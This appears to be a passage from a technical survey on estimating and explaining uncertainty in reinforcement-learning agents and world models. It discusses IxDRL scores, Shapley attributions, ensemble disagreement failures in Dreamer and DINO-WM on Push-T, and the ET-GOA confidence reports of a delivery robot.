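The Breakout formula also has a flaw. It starts from Leik's dispersion index D, which is 0 when one value is certain, about 0.5 when all values are equally likely, and 1 when half the probability lies at each extreme. The toolkit then computes 1 − 4|D − 0.5| for each action and averages the results. An action equally likely to lead to the best or the worst possible result therefore scores −1, the same as an action with a certain result, so users who rely on the score would miss the greatest risk the agent could take.

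### Results for Hopper

The Hopper agent controls three joints and observes 11 numbers describing the positions and velocities of its body parts. It trained for 150,000 steps with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which improves the policy using rollouts from the ensemble. Sequeira and Gervasio then recorded 1,000 test runs. The agent performed very well, with a mean total reward of 3,415.

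Mean familiarity was close to 1 and stochasticity was low. Both results are plausible, since the simulator is deterministic and the agent was hopping in the conditions it had trained in. But in these conditions, a useless score would look much like a useful one. A better test would start the robot in unusual poses and check whether familiarity falls when prediction error rises. The toolkit needs only the next observation to measure that error, but the published analysis does not compare it with familiarity.

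A heavier torso would be a harder test, because the models might all make the same error, and familiarity would then stay high even as the robot fell.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using low familiarity to find parts of the environment that need more exploration or a person's help. Each score uses only data up to the current step, so an agent could raise an alert while it is running. They did not test such alerts or run a user study of the toolkit.

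### Attribution in StarCraft II

To explain a score, the toolkit trains a second model to predict it from human-readable features, then divides the prediction among those features. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) is the source of both this method and the StarCraft II agent used in the 2023 work. The agent commands a small army that must destroy an enemy command centre. On the way, it can win extra units, including Banshees, which are aircraft that the centre's defenders can't shoot down. In 1,000 test games, the agent destroyed the command centre 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and ran out of time in the rest.

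The agent's input is a set of map layers, which would make a poor explanation, so Sequeira and colleagues instead described each moment with 529 numerical features, such as the distance to the command centre and the health of each force. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on about 1.3 million moments to predict 13 scores from these features. The trees predicted most scores well but predicted two kinds poorly, and the researchers left those out of the analysis.

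The division into shares uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the predicted score. Starting from a baseline, the method adds features one at a time and records how much each changes the score. A feature's share is its average effect over all possible orders:

φⱼ = average over orders of [v(S with j) − v(S)]

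where S is the set of features added before feature j, and v(S) is the score when only those features are known. The shares add up to the difference between the score and its baseline. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the cost therefore grows exponentially. With 529 features there are about 10¹⁵⁹ subsets. Decision trees allow a much faster method, which is one reason the researchers chose them.

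In one game, the agent's confidence about what to do with its Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. A replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the agent's units began to attack enemy ground troops. The features with the largest attribution shares were consistent with this explanation. The researchers did not change those features in the game to see whether confidence recovered, so the explanation is still only a plausible reading of one replay.

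None of the 13 scores measured familiarity or stochasticity. The StarCraft II agent had no transition model, so the experiment attributed its value estimates and confidence in actions, not uncertainty about the next state. The toolkit's code can train a second model for any available score, including Hopper's familiarity, but the published attribution results cover only StarCraft II.

### Causes of uncertainty and uncertain outcomes

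Attributing an uncertain prediction to features can mean identifying which current features make the next state hard to predict, or which features of the next state are hard to predict. These can be different features. If the corridor robot drives onto a wet patch, the wet floor makes the robot's next position uncertain, but the wetness itself is easy to predict because the floor will still be wet a moment later.

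Finding the uncertain parts of the next state takes little extra work. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) measures ensemble disagreement by the trace of a covariance matrix, which is the sum of the prediction variances for each component. If these variances are 0.01 for a robot's height, 0.50 for its forward speed and 0.02 for the angle of its foot, the total is 0.53, and forward speed accounts for 94% of it.

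However, the components need a common scale before their variances can be compared, because measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would raise its variance from 0.01 to 100. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) splits an ensemble's whole covariance matrix into the usual noise and disagreement terms, which would make it possible to break down each one separately.

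Finding the current features responsible is harder, because it requires a comparison with situations in which those features are absent.

### Averages and Shapley values on one example

Suppose workers put a warning cone on some wet patches in the corridor, but never on a dry floor. The robot's uncertainty about moving forward is 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.9 on a wet one, with or without a cone.

| Situation | Visits | Uncertainty |
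|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, no cone | 900 | 0.1 |
| Wet floor, no cone | 90 | 0.9 |
| Wet floor, cone | 10 | 0.9 |
| Dry floor, cone | 0 | unknown |

The Frogger average gives the cone a score of 0.9, the score of the only situation with a cone. The wet floor also gets 0.9. Weighting by visits changes neither score, because every visit with either feature has an uncertainty of 0.9. As in Frogger, neither average isolates the effect of a single feature, so they can't show that the cone makes no difference.

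To calculate Shapley values for a wet floor with a cone, we use a dry floor without a cone as the baseline and assume for now that a cone on a dry floor would leave the uncertainty at 0.1.

| Order | Effect of the cone | Effect of the wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cone first, then wet floor | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Wet floor first, then cone | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.8 |

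Most people would want this answer, but it depends on the model's prediction for a situation the robot has never met, a cone on a dry floor. If the model predicted an uncertainty of 0.9 there, each feature would get 0.4. A simple second model would probably predict 0.1, because the 90 visits to wet floors without cones show that a wet floor is enough to explain the rise. If every wet patch had a cone, the data could not distinguish the two features.

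If the score measures epistemic uncertainty, the attribution can also be misleading. The transition models were never trained on a cone on a dry floor, so they may disagree about it simply because the combination is new. Running the ensemble on this input could then give a high score that is attributed to the cone, when the attribution calculation itself created the unfamiliar combination. A second model trained only on recorded scores avoids this effect, but it only estimates what the ensemble would output.

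The most reliable remedy is to put a cone on a dry tile and let the robot drive past it a few times.

### Correlated features and the choice of baseline

"Without the cone" can also mean several things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common ways to handle an absent feature. A method can set the feature to a fixed reference value, as in the calculation above. It can draw the value from the data while ignoring the known features, which gives a marginal Shapley value. Or it can draw only values that are likely given the known features, which gives a conditional Shapley value. The table applies all three to the cone on the wet floor, again assuming an uncertainty of 0.1 for a cone on a dry floor where the method needs that value.

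| Method | Cone | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with or without weighting by visits | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley, fixed baseline (dry floor, no cone) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley, marginal | 0 | 0.72 |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last two rows start from the average uncertainty over all 1,000 visits, which is 0.18, so the shares in each row add up to 0.72 (0.9 − 0.18). The conditional version gives the cone half the credit because a cone always signals a wet floor, and knowing either feature is enough to expect an uncertainty of 0.9. It also never evaluates the unseen combination of a cone and a dry floor.

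The conditional value is useful for choosing what the robot should look for, because a cone warns of a slippery floor. The marginal value is better suited to deciding what to change, since removing the cone would not make the floor less slippery. Neither value is a causal effect unless the underlying model also represents what would happen after a change. Sarpong and Commey note that the two values agree in general only when the features are independent, and can differ by an arbitrary factor when the features are perfectly correlated, so an attribution is incomplete if it doesn't specify which version it uses.

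The baseline can change the answer just as much. Suppose the robot works in a building where 95% of the floors it visits are wet. Its average uncertainty is 0.86, so a marginal Shapley value gives the wet floor only 0.04. The floor is as slippery as before, but the robot's uncertainty there is now close to its average. The StarCraft II analysis also measures shares relative to an average, so a condition present in nearly every game could get a small share even if it had a large effect.

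*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data with named features rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice among zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution. For a robot, a sensible reference point is a situation that its operators already consider safe, because the attribution then shows why the current situation is worse.

### Shapley values for entropy

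The examples so far start from an already computed uncertainty score. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, instead defined Shapley values for the entropy of a prediction. Their first example is an outcome with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary Shapley values explain the predicted mean, so they attribute it entirely to X, even though Z determines how uncertain the prediction is.

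Watson and colleagues consider two ways to compute the entropy when some features are unknown, and the choice matters for a transition model. Suppose a door is open half the time, and the robot moves forward if and only if it is open. One method averages the predictions over the door's states and then computes the entropy. The averaged prediction is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit, so learning the door's state removes 1 bit of uncertainty. The other method computes the entropy of the prediction for each state and then averages. Both entropies are zero, so this method attributes no uncertainty to the door.

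The 1-bit answer helps in deciding which sensors the robot needs, while the zero answer helps in finding out why a prediction is still uncertain when the robot has all its sensor readings. Watson and colleagues use the averaging method in their experiments. With an ensemble, they can apply it to total entropy or to its aleatoric and epistemic parts separately.

In one test with ten features, five determined the mean of the outcome and the other five determined its variance. Shapley values for the variance were close to zero for the features that affected only the mean, as they should be. With half of the feature values missing, the method still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Watson and colleagues also added noise to one feature in each of four medical and sensor datasets, and the method identified the altered feature. These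 were all ordinary prediction tasks with one outcome, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Next states with several components

A next state usually has many components, and a feature can affect how they vary together without affecting how any one of them varies. Suppose a robot carries a tray in both hands, and the difference in height between the hands determines whether the tray tips over. The predicted height of each hand has a variance of 1 square centimetre whether or not the grip is firm. The two heights have a correlation of 0.9 when the grip is firm and vary independently otherwise. A firm grip therefore cuts the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.2 square centimetres.

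A separate attribution for each hand would give the grip a share of zero. Any other method that satisfies the Shapley axioms would have the same problem, because *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that such methods must treat each output separately when there are several.

Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, get around this limit by turning the whole prediction into one number, its joint entropy, before dividing it among features. Their method, published in September 2026, has three levels. The marginal level explains the entropy of each component alone, the sequential level explains what each component adds once the earlier ones are known, and the joint level explains the total. A fourth quantity isolates the effect on dependence:

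cross-component share = sum of marginal shares − joint share

For the tray, the marginal shares are zero relative to a baseline of no firm grip. The joint share is ½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = −0.83 nats, so the cross-component share is 0.83 nats. The grip reduces joint uncertainty only by making the hands move together.

Koenen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features and four outcomes. One feature affected only the correlation between outcomes. Its share was exactly zero at the marginal level but large in the cross-component term. A feature that affected only the mean had a share of zero at every level. In a model of bicycle rentals over eight periods of a day, the morning temperature on one weekend reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast while making the periods more dependent on each other.

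The sequential shares depend on the order of the components. The steps of a rollout have a natural order, unlike the parts of a single state, so this level suits rollouts better. The method separates ignorance from randomness only if the model's predictions already do, and it also has the problems that baselines and correlated features cause. Koenen and colleagues applied it to forecasts, not to an agent's transition model.

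### Checking the shares

*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, November 2026) uses Shapley values to explain a reinforcement learning agent's uncertainty about its total reward. The method trains a single network with random features hidden, so the network learns to handle missing information. The agent uses the same network to choose its actions. The method separates uncertainty caused by the hidden features from randomness that remains when the agent sees everything.

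The experiments use tic-tac-toe and a small version of Minesweeper because the shares can be calculated exactly in these games. The table shows how closely two methods matched the exact ranking of features for the remaining randomness, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Game | EXPOSURE | Separate explanation model |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, stronger opponent | 0.85 | 0.59 |
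| Minesweeper | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The separate model performed worse in all three settings. Unlike the trees in IxDRL, it learns to predict the agent's values from partly hidden input, but the comparison still shows that an explanation model can miss much of what it is meant to explain. Farhadyar and colleagues also caution that uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate even when their ranking is correct. Their method explains uncertainty about reward rather than the next state, and it does not cover epistemic uncertainty, so it can't identify which features make a situation unfamiliar to the agent.

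## Dreamer and Push-T: disagreement in image-based world models

Hopper's transition models receive 11 numbers that describe the robot's body. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task, so image-based world models convert each image into a latent state and make their predictions in that latent space. Researchers also use ensemble disagreement in these models to penalise uncertain rollouts or cut them short. Three papers from 2026 tested whether disagreement still tracks prediction error, and each found conditions in which it doesn't.

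### From images to latent states

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images, relies on a recurrent state space model (RSSM). As Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe it, the latent state has a recurrent part, which summarises the history, and a random part, which the model samples at each step. An RSSM can compute the next latent state in two ways. Its transition model uses only the current latent state and the action, while its representation model also uses the new image. Training minimises

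error in reconstructing the image and reward + divergence between the two latent distributions

The first term makes the latent state retain what is in the image. The second trains the transition model to predict, without the image, the latent state that the representation model would infer from it. After training, the transition model can run on its own outputs for many steps, and Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined rollouts.

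DINO-WM, the world model in the Push-T experiment, encodes images with DINOv2, an existing encoder whose weights stay frozen. DINOv2 divides each frame into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which together form the frame's latent state. A separate predictor takes the latent states of three frames, together with the actions, and outputs the latent state of the next frame. It is trained to match DINOv2's encoding of the frame that actually followed, so the model never has to reconstruct an image. The predictor outputs a single latent state with no variance, so disagreement among several predictors is one of the few uncertainty scores available before the robot acts.

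### Latent error and physical error

The error of such a model is a distance between latent states, which depends on how the encoder scales each feature. Suppose an encoder represents a scene with two numbers, ten times its brightness (from 0 to 1) and a block's position in pixels divided by 100. An error of 0.1 in the predicted brightness is then a latent error of 1, while an error of 50 pixels in the block's predicted position is a latent error of only 0.5, even though the position error is much worse for a robot that has to push the block.

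In the extreme case, an encoder maps every image to the same point, so prediction is perfect but useless. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this kind with LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor together. Removing the term that keeps its latent states spread out reduced prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task.

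They also tested the normal version of LeWorldModel on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. From each of 64 starting positions, they ranked 300 action sequences by how close to the goal the model predicted each would end. The rank correlation with the true physical error was 0.193. When they replaced each predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual outcome, the correlation rose to 0.631. Much of the ranking error therefore came from the predictor, but even perfect latent predictions would have ranked the sequences imperfectly. On Cube, a block-moving task, the correlation was close to zero even with encodings of the real outcomes.

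A prediction with less error can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the goal is at 20 on some latent scale, and two actions lead to 10 and 12, so the second is better. Predictions of 15 and 17 have a mean squared error of 25 but rank the actions correctly, while predictions of 11.5 and 10.5 have an error of 2.25 and rank them the wrong way round. Min and colleagues tested four other kinds of model on four tasks, and in 14 of the 16 combinations, most of the error was a shift common to all the actions. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the physical ranking more than correcting only the shift, even though it left more latent error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shift worked better.

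Image-based world models are particularly weak at representing motion. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that positions could be decoded from latent states with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, while velocity errors were 3 to 22%. Models trained on the simulator's true state did much better on velocity than models trained on images. A single image contains no velocity, so an image-based model has to infer it from several frames.

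*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a similar gap for the effects of actions. Three LeWorldModel runs predicted how small changes in action would affect a simulated cheetah five steps later. The predicted change in the whole latent state was close to the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. Checking only the whole state would have missed an error in the predicted effect on the cheetah's speed, which was the quantity that mattered for the task. That prediction was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

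### Latent drift in Dreamer-style models

Berger and colleagues published their test of Dreamer-style models in April 2026. They trained RSSMs on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task, they did five training runs of 1 million steps with different random seeds. They repeated everything with the RSSM version that later Dreamer agents use, whose random part consists of categories instead of continuous numbers.

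For each run, they trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured the networks' disagreement using the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, as MACURA does. They then collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting states. In some rollouts, real images corrected the latent state before each prediction, while in others the model ran on its own predictions, as it does when Dreamer trains a policy.

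Physical error was measured with a decoder trained to convert latent states into the positions of the robot's body parts. The error is the mean absolute difference between the decoded positions and those the simulator produces when it replays the same actions. Adding the decoder had almost no effect on how well the agents performed.

Disagreement was high at first in rollouts that began in unfamiliar states, but it soon fell to about the level of rollouts from familiar states, even though the physical error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the transition model tends to move towards latent states common in training, whether or not the real robot would go there.

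Suppose a simulated cheetah has fallen on its back. The training data contain few examples of this, so the five networks disagree about the first few steps. The rollout then moves to a latent state that resembles normal running, which is common in the training data, so the networks agree. From that point, the model predicts normal running while the simulated cheetah is still on its back.

Failures are usually easier to detect in ensembles that predict numerical states. In a comparison on HalfCheetah, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and its error and disagreement both stayed high. An algorithm with a disagreement threshold would have stopped that rollout, but it could accept the Dreamer rollout again after a few steps.

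Drift also affected the predicted reward. Berger and colleagues compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. The difference was close to zero when real images corrected the latent state, but rollouts without images consistently overestimated the reward. A trained agent's data consist largely of successful behaviour, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar states also tends to drift towards high rewards. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts without images, so the policy can learn to choose actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

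The paper plots the physical and reward discrepancies without giving summary numbers, so it supports the direction of these effects better than their size. The evidence for the attractor is a set of two-dimensional plots of latent trajectories, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. They defined unfamiliar starting states as the ten with the highest disagreement in each run, which creates a selection effect, because a score chosen for being extreme would tend to fall afterwards even without drift. An earlier version of the paper avoided this problem by starting the robots in hand-designed poses, such as a walker lying on its back. Disagreement fell quickly there too, while physical errors stayed large.

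One possible remedy is to add up disagreement from the start of the rollout, as Frauenknecht and colleagues do in their 2026 method for robots with numerical states. The total can't fall, so it would preserve the early warning. Berger and colleagues examined disagreement one step at a time, so their results don't show whether the total would follow error better.

### Push-T: one step ahead and many steps ahead

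*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 2026) tested disagreement on Push-T with three DINO-WM predictors, each trained on a resampled set of 4,000 episodes. A small network called a probe decodes block positions from latent states. Physical error is the distance between the position decoded from the predicted latent state and the block's true position, measured in pixels of a 512-pixel-wide simulator frame. In that frame, the T-shaped block is 120 pixels across and its limbs are 30 pixels thick.

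The researchers used the ensemble for open-loop prediction and for monitoring. In open loop, it received one real frame and a sequence of actions, then predicted up to 50 steps ahead using its own predictions as input, as it would during planning. In monitoring, it received the last three real frames and predicted one step ahead.

For one-step predictions in conditions like those in training, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error. This is slightly below the 0.58 to 0.79 that Lu and colleagues found for MOReL's disagreement score on simulated robots with numerical states. A random prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than a random prediction from the rest 80% of the time. Part of the correlation arises because a moving block is harder to predict, but the correlation was still 0.41 after controlling for the block's movement.

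In open loop, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by step 15. Giving the model three real frames at the start instead of one made no difference. Disagreement and error both grow during a rollout, so a test that pools predictions from all steps can make disagreement look like a much better predictor of error than it is. When Khan and Šiljak pooled them, the step number alone ranked errors as well as disagreement did. The step number can't help a planner choose between two plans of the same length, and by step 15 disagreement would help only a little.

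This differs from the drift in Dreamer. Disagreement in the DINO-WM ensemble kept rising over 50 steps in familiar conditions, so its overall level still indicated that long rollouts are less reliable, but it became much less useful for identifying which ones had gone wrong. Vakalis tested a similar model built on DINOv2 and found that its predictions moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but did not find the full pattern specified in advance as evidence of an attractor. Drift that hides error may therefore depend on the type of model.

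### Changing the floor, the lighting and the block

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through a rollout. They ran these tests in monitoring mode, because in open loop the ensemble receives no new frames and its predictions can't respond to the change. They compared each of 200 rollouts with an otherwise identical one without the change. A value of 1 in the table means no difference.

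| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, physical error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. If an alarm went off whenever disagreement exceeded a threshold, and that threshold were set so that 5% of normal rollouts triggered it, only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor would trigger it. The robot would therefore seem safer on the slippery floor than on the normal one.

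The moment of the shove is a weaker test, because nothing in the ensemble's input could have predicted it. Two steps later, the displaced block was in the input frames, and disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

The lighting change had no effect on the physics, and the 1.04 comes from small probe errors on the relit images. But the lighting change raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did. A robot could probably tolerate this small rise of 13%. The fall in disagreement on the slippery floor is the more serious failure.

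Khan and Šiljak checked whether the block's movement could explain that fall. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, and the block moved nearly twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. When they compared only steps with similar block movement, disagreement fell in every group, to between 0.55 and 0.86 of its normal level. The probe doesn't explain the result either. When they compared its reading of the prediction with its reading of the real next frame, which cancels the bias the two readings share, the rise in physical error increased from 2.79 to 3.04.

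### Removing motion from the input

A slippery floor can look exactly like a normal one. The evidence that it is slippery is how the block moves from one frame to the next, so Khan and Šiljak tested whether the predictors use that motion.

They kept the real current frame and action and changed only the two earlier frames. In one version, they replaced both with copies of the current frame, which made the block appear still. In another, they used frames from a different rollout. They ran the test on 40 rollouts with their three predictors and the fully trained DINO-WM model that its developers released.

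On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three real frames. A predictor that used this motion would predict further sliding, and should do much worse when the frames show the block at rest. But removing the motion changed the latent error by less than 3% for all four networks. The released model did slightly better without it, and its median error in the block's position fell from 16.4 to 16.1 pixels.

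Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different rollout raised latent error by 6 to 65% and disagreement by 24 to 28%, while replacing them with copies of the current frame raised disagreement by only 5%. The predictors are therefore sensitive to what the earlier frames contain, but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

The same three encoded frames contained enough information for a simple classifier to often tell a slippery floor from a normal one. Given an example of each, the classifier scored the slippery one higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khan and Šiljak caution that it may have recognised where the block ended up on the slippery floor instead of how it moved, and they haven't yet separated the two explanations.

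The predictors didn't learn to use motion because the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame in the training data. All of that data came from the normal floor, with the same friction, where the block stops as soon as the pusher leaves it. All three predictors therefore learned that the block stays where it is once the pusher has left. If it slides another 15 pixels on a slippery floor, all three are wrong by 15 pixels and their disagreement is close to zero.

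Unlike the straight-line models that agreed on a wrong answer, the Push-T predictors can fit their training data, but they can do so without learning about friction. This explains why disagreement does not rise, but it is less clear why it falls. One possible reason is that a sliding block is more often out of the pusher's reach, where the predictors agree most closely that nothing will move.

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, because training would not lead any of its members to use the block's motion. They did not test this. They expect that training on floors with different friction would fix this case, but the next robot might have a heavier block to push or a worn gripper, which could also be missing from the data. A more general approach would be to estimate the current dynamics from recent history. One existing method does this for a walking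 robot, using about half a second of past states and actions to adjust to friction and load.

The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% of the released model's steps on 21% of its episodes, and their latent error on new data was more than twice as high. Every pair of members gave the same overall result as all three, and so did MOReL's largest-distance score. The motion test also gave the same result on the released model, but that is a single network and has no disagreement to measure. It is therefore unknown how a fully trained ensemble would behave on the slippery floor. The results also cover only one task, one type of world model and a simulator without randomness.

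### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

A robot can encounter state-action pairs (s,a) that differ from those in its training data, which is called covariate shift. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) can also change, so that the same state and action now lead to a different result. This is called concept shift.

Ensemble disagreement is designed to detect inputs for which training data are scarce, such as images of a red carpet newly laid in the corridor robot's path. These images are unfamiliar even if the carpet has the same grip as the old floor and the dynamics are unchanged. If someone instead waxes the floor without changing its appearance, the dynamics change but the images stay familiar, so the ensemble members all make the predictions they learned before the waxing, as a count table would.

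The boundary depends on what the model uses as input. If the robot's predictor used the last few seconds of motion, a longer slide than usual would be an unfamiliar input, and the ensemble might disagree about it. The three frames in Push-T could have provided information about recent motion, but the predictors had learned to ignore it.

Disagreement can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Vakalis tested five predictors that use frozen DINOv2 features, this time on the simulated cheetah. Disagreement ranked prediction errors with a correlation of 0.678 for situations and actions typical of a trained policy, but only 0.027 for random ones, where the 95% confidence interval included zero. A further test varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less typical of the trained policy. These errors are in the latent features, so even the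 0.678 correlation doesn't show that disagreement would identify the worst physical errors.

Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement responded weakly to unfamiliar actions in Push-T as well. By the tenth step of an open-loop rollout, the median physical error was 99 pixels for unusual action sequences and 38 for normal ones, a factor of 2.6. Disagreement was only 1.2 times as high, and by step 50 it was lower than for normal actions. An ensemble can thus detect an unusual input and still greatly underestimate the prediction error.

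Disagreement ranked errors better for two other models in Vakalis's tests. In tests that included both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlation was 0.776 for TD-MPC2, another world model that predicts latent states, and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the DINOv2 predictors but slightly worsened it for these two models, lowering the correlations to 0.756 and 0.388. A correction that works for one world model therefore has to be tested again before it is used on another.

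### Observed prediction error

Once the next image arrives, the robot can encode it and compare the result with the latent state it predicted. In Push-T, this observed prediction error rose by a factor of 2.08 on the slippery floor, 1.30 with higher friction and 5.08 after the shove. With a threshold that 5% of normal rollouts would exceed, prediction error detected 85% of the 80-pixel shoves, while disagreement detected 6%.

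Cao and Bansal (2026) independently found a similar result in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a Dreamer-style model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The observed latent error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. They use this error to decide when a safety filter should override the robot's action.

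Observed error comes too late to prevent the first mistake. The robot can use it to detect that the block has started to slide, but a planner choosing among imagined pushes needs that information beforehand. Observed error is useful mainly when the change lasts several steps and the first mistake is small enough to recover from.

The observed error is also a latent error, so it can respond to appearance. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested LeWorldModel on Push-T with the physical state held fixed and objects recoloured by equal amounts. Switching the target between blue and orange changed the observed error in the same direction in 233 of 256 episodes. For V-JEPA 2, a large video model, prediction error did not consistently distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. Before using a rise in observed error as evidence that the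 floor has changed, a robot's developers need to measure how much the error rises when only the colours or lighting change.

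## A delivery robot that revises its reported confidence

A robot can also use observed prediction error to revise its forecast for the rest of a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) presents an algorithm for this, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA). Before a delivery, the robot simulates the task and reports its confidence that it will reach a target outcome, such as arriving within a time limit. During the delivery, it compares each observation with its prediction for that step. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot simulates the remaining steps again and reports a new confidence.

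The intended users are people such as search-and-rescue teams, who decide where to send the robot and when to drive it themselves. A report made before departure goes out of date if debris falls across the route. Repeating the whole assessment at every step would keep the report current, but simulating a long task is slow.

### From simulated runs to a confidence score

The simulated runs give a distribution of outcomes, and the user chooses a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, combine the two into a score:

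score = (U − L) / (U + L)

U is the average amount by which the runs beat the threshold, counting any run that misses it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting any run that beats the threshold as zero. The score is 1 if every run beats the threshold and −1 if every run misses it. ET-GOA uses a scale from 0 to 1, where the score becomes U / (U + L).

Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to make a delivery. In ten simulated runs, it arrives 10 seconds early eight times and 40 seconds late twice. U is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the score is 0.5, although the robot was on time in 80% of the runs. If the two late runs had been only 5 seconds late, L would be 1 and the score 0.89. The score depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their likelihood, so an operator who reads it as a probability of success will be misled.

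A follow-up paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), translates the scores into five labels, from "very bad confidence" to "very good confidence", with 0.5 labelled "fair". The printed formula omits the logarithm that Israelsen and colleagues apply to the ratio U/L. Without it, no score could fall below 0.5, but Conlon and colleagues report scores close to zero, so their software probably includes it.

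### The Surprise Index

The Surprise Index determines when the robot reassesses. It is the total probability of all the outcomes that the model considered less likely than the one observed:

SI(e) = Σ P(e′), over all outcomes e′ with P(e′) < P(e)

A low value means the observation was surprising. The table shows a hypothetical prediction of the number of craters in view at one step, with a threshold of 0.05.

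| Craters observed | Predicted probability | Surprise Index | Reassess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | Yes |

The index depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a favorable observation can also trigger a reassessment. For example, if the model had predicted three craters with probability 0.70 and none with probability 0.03, seeing no craters would be surprising.

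With a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate can differ from 5%. If the prediction in the table is exactly right, the robot will see two or more craters 10% of the time and reassess unnecessarily. The closely related p-value, which also includes the probability of the observed outcome, would be 0.10 for two craters and 0.03 for three, so only three craters would trigger a reassessment. The published definition also fails when the model is certain. If the model gives "no craters" a probability of 1 and the robot sees none, every other outcome has probability 0, so the index is 0 and a perfect prediction gets the score for the greatest possible surprise. Software that uses the index needs a separate rule for this case.

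Continuous measurements avoid these problems as long as the predicted distribution has some spread. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact formula for Gaussian predictions:

SI(y) = 1 − F( (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) )

Here μ and Σ are the predicted mean and covariance, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured number. For a single measurement, the index falls to 0.05 when the observation is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. If the model is correct, every value of the index between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 5% of checks fall below the 0.05 threshold by chance. Over 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. In ET-GOA, a false alarm mostly wastes computing time, because a correct model will give about the same confidence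 when the robot reruns it.

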